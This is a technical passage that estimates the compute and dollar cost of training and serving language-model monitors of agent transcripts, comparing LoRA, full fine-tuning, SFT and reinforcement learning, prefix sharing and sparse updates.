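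A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, so reading or writing a token takes about 2 × 8 billion operations. Training on a token takes about 4 × 8 billion with LoRA and 6 × 8 billion with full fine-tuning. SFT trains on 4,000 × 10,000 = 40 million tokens, and reinforcement learning on 4,000 × 8 × 10,500 = 336 million. The table gives the arithmetic in units of 10¹⁸ operations and leaves out attention.

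| Method | Training | Sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, LoRA | 1.3 | none | 1.3 |
| SFT, full fine-tuning | 1.9 | none | 1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 10.8 | 0.9 | 11.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning | 16.1 | 0.9 | 17.0 |

Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cuts the total computation by about a third, and switching from reinforcement learning to SFT cuts it by a factor of nine. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need just under an hour for SFT with LoRA, eight hours for reinforcement learning with LoRA, and twelve for reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning would have to be spread over several GPUs to fit in memory. Writing answers one token at a time uses a GPU inefficiently, so sampling takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

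A transcript needs no training step if its eight answers all earn the same reward. If this is true of half the transcripts, the training steps take half as much compute, but the team still has to sample all the answers.

Reinforcement learning costs more than SFT but may not produce a better monitor, since single-token SFT did about as well in Martin and Roger's comparison. The best monitor was trained with both methods, and adding SFT before reinforcement learning would raise the cost in this example by only about a tenth.

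### Processing each transcript only once

Reinforcement learning takes so much compute in this example mainly because training processes each long transcript eight times, once for every short answer. All eight copies produce identical internal states, so one forward pass through the transcript is enough. The backward passes differ, but backpropagation through the transcript is linear in the incoming gradients, so training software can add up the gradients from the eight answers and send the sum back through the transcript once.

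The software then trains on 10,000 + 8 × 500 = 14,000 tokens per transcript instead of 84,000, a sixth as many. The total falls from 11.6 × 10¹⁸ to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations with LoRA, and from 17.0 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, reinforcement learning then needs about twice as much arithmetic as SFT, so the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT is no longer much larger than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

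*Prefix Grouper* (2025) does this by placing one copy of the prompt and all its answers in a single pass. In *PrefixFlow* (2026), Li, He and colleagues process the prompt separately, which makes the work easier to split across GPUs. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about retrieved documents, with 16 answers per question and prompts that made up about 95% of each text. The weight updates ran 6.1 times as fast, and the reward rose from about 0.31 to 0.65 with or without PrefixFlow. Whole training steps ran only 1.9 times as fast, because updates had taken 51% of each step's original time.

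The method suits monitors because they have long prompts and short outputs. It would save almost nothing in mathematics and programming, where Li and colleagues found that prompts make up only 2% to 8% of the tokens.

A monitor that scores an agent after every action would repeat even more text, since each input contains all the earlier ones. *psRL* (2026) cut agent transcripts into inputs like these on two benchmarks, and 90% and 95% of the tokens in a batch repeated the beginning of another input. With whole transcripts, only 12% to 14% did.

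### What training services charge

Martin and Roger trained their monitors on Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that trains LoRA adapters. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists these rates for Qwen3-8B, per million tokens: $0.44 for training, $0.195 for reading a prompt, $0.039 for rereading one from the cache, and $0.60 for generating output. SFT in the worked example trains on 40 million tokens, which costs $17.60. Reinforcement learning costs $148 for training and $28 for sampling, assuming seven of the eight readings of each transcript come from the cache.

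| Model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $18 | $176 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (3 billion weights active per token) | $47 | $460 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $164 | $1,535 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion active) | $1,280 | $11,728 |

The ratio between the methods is again nine to ten. Tinker's price list discounts repeated prompts in sampling but not in training. If Tinker charged for each transcript only once in training, reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B would cost about $53.

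These prices cover only LoRA, so they are not enough to calculate what an adapter saves over full fine-tuning. Together AI, a competing service, offers both methods at different rates. It charges separately, by the minute, for hosting on a dedicated server.

### Tina

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) cheaply trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model using reinforcement learning (GRPO) with rank-32 adapters, on two GPUs that rent for about $1 an hour each. Their best model cost $8 to train and $1 to test. A full pass over the data cost $14, and all the experiments in the paper cost $798, including $288 for testing.

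The paper's estimate of a 260-fold saving compares the $14 run with another project that spent $3,629 on full fine-tuning with different data. The project whose data and recipe the best Tina model copied spent $42 on full fine-tuning, three times as much as Tina. LoRA saves at most a third of the arithmetic, so most of the 260-fold saving must come from other differences, such as the amount of training and the length of the answers.

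The improvement was also smaller than the headline result suggests. The best model averaged 50.6% on six tests, up from 41.2% before training, but Wang and colleagues picked it from 17 checkpoints of one run. The checkpoints just before and after it scored 43.6% and 43.1%, and all 17 averaged 46.0%. The starting model's score was also low by chance, and its average over the six tests rose to about 44.5% when Wang and colleagues repeated the three smallest tests ten times. The typical gain in that run was therefore closer to 1.5 points than to nine.

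### Labels and testing

Labels cost the same whether the team trains an adapter or all of the model's weights. For their cyber harm data, Martin and Roger had one model write 53,333 conversations and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade each on six criteria. They kept 46,623 of the conversations.

Labelling can cost more than training. If Kimi-K3.1-Pro read the 4,000 transcripts in the worked example and wrote 500 tokens about each, Tinker would charge about $290, compared with $176 for the most expensive way to train the Qwen3-8B monitor. Human labellers would cost far more. A 10,000-token transcript has about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read at 250 words per minute, so reading all 4,000 once would take 2,000 hours.

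Testing a monitor can also take more computation than training it. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a team might want enough harmless transcripts to expect at least ten false alarms, which means at least 10,000 transcripts. Running the monitor on 10,000 transcripts takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than the SFT run with LoRA.

Adapters do help when a team has to try several settings, such as different learning rates. Six rank-32 adapters can train together on one frozen 8B model in about 24 GB before activations, while six full fine-tuning runs would need 768 GB. Zhu and colleagues found that their software, which also trains several adapters at once, was on average 1.47 times as fast as a standard training system.

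### Running many monitors on one model

The same sharing works when the monitors are in use, so a server can handle requests for different monitors in one batch. It multiplies all the inputs by W together, then adds the output of the requested monitor's adapter to each result. Thinking Machines Lab says the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang support this.

A rank-32 adapter for an 8B model takes up about 175 MB in bf16. Twenty monitors and their shared base model fit in 19.5 GB, compared with 320 GB for twenty fully fine-tuned models. The saving matters most for monitors that run rarely, since each fully fine-tuned one would occupy 16 GB even when idle.

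Twenty monitors that share a base model but use different adapters normally have to process the same transcript twenty times, because each adapter changes the model's internal states. The monitors that Oldfield and colleagues built keep the adapter off until the conversation ends, so they can all share one pass over the conversation. If each monitor's question is 100 tokens long, twenty such monitors would process about 12,000 tokens for a 10,000-token conversation, instead of 202,000.

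A monitor that checks many transcripts soon uses more compute reading them than it used in training. Reading one 10,000-token transcript takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the reinforcement learning run with LoRA uses as much compute as reading about 73,000 transcripts, and SFT as much as reading 8,000. At Tinker's rate for reading prompts, a million transcripts would cost $1,950. If the monitor also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each one, the total would be $2,250.

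### Why sparse updates do not make training cheaper

Even if reinforcement learning leaves about 99% of the stored weights unchanged at each step, the software can't skip those weights in advance, because it has to calculate the update to determine which stored values will change. Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient, and the master copy has to record even updates too small to change the rounded weights.

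The changes are also too scattered to allow skipping whole matrices. Hu and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward matrices for each token, and found that 98% of the model's feed-forward matrices still had at least one changed weight in every one of ten consecutive steps. Skipping isolated weights would save little, because GPUs multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time.

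Knowing in advance which weights to train would not help much more than using an adapter. Training would still need the forward pass and the gradient for x, so it could skip at most the same third of the arithmetic. If 20% of an 8B model's weights needed training, their gradients and optimizer data would bring total memory to about 38 GB before activations, more than twice what a rank-32 adapter needs.

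Training can become faster when the trainers choose beforehand which whole columns of weights to train. Ko compared PaCA, which does this, with LoRA in SFT on LLaMA2-7B. PaCA took 6 hours 4 minutes and LoRA took 7 hours 17 minutes, with almost the same score on a test of general knowledge (52.0% and 52.2%). Applying PaCA only to the top three quarters of the layers let the backward pass stop early, which cut the time to 5 hours 16 minutes without lowering the score. Using only the top half lowered the score to 47.1%. These savings come from choosing columns and layers in advance, and do not depend on the scattered pattern that rounding reveals.

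The proven use of sparse updates is to reduce the data sent when transferring weights between machines. Hu and colleagues cut this data by a factor of about 60 to 101 for models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that sparse updates lower the connection speed a 7B model needs to keep its GPUs busy 90% of the time from 20 gigabits per second to about 0.2.

A team that trains only an adapter has little need for this method. Its machines already hold the frozen weights and only have to exchange the adapter, which is 175 MB at rank 32 and about 5 MB at rank 1.
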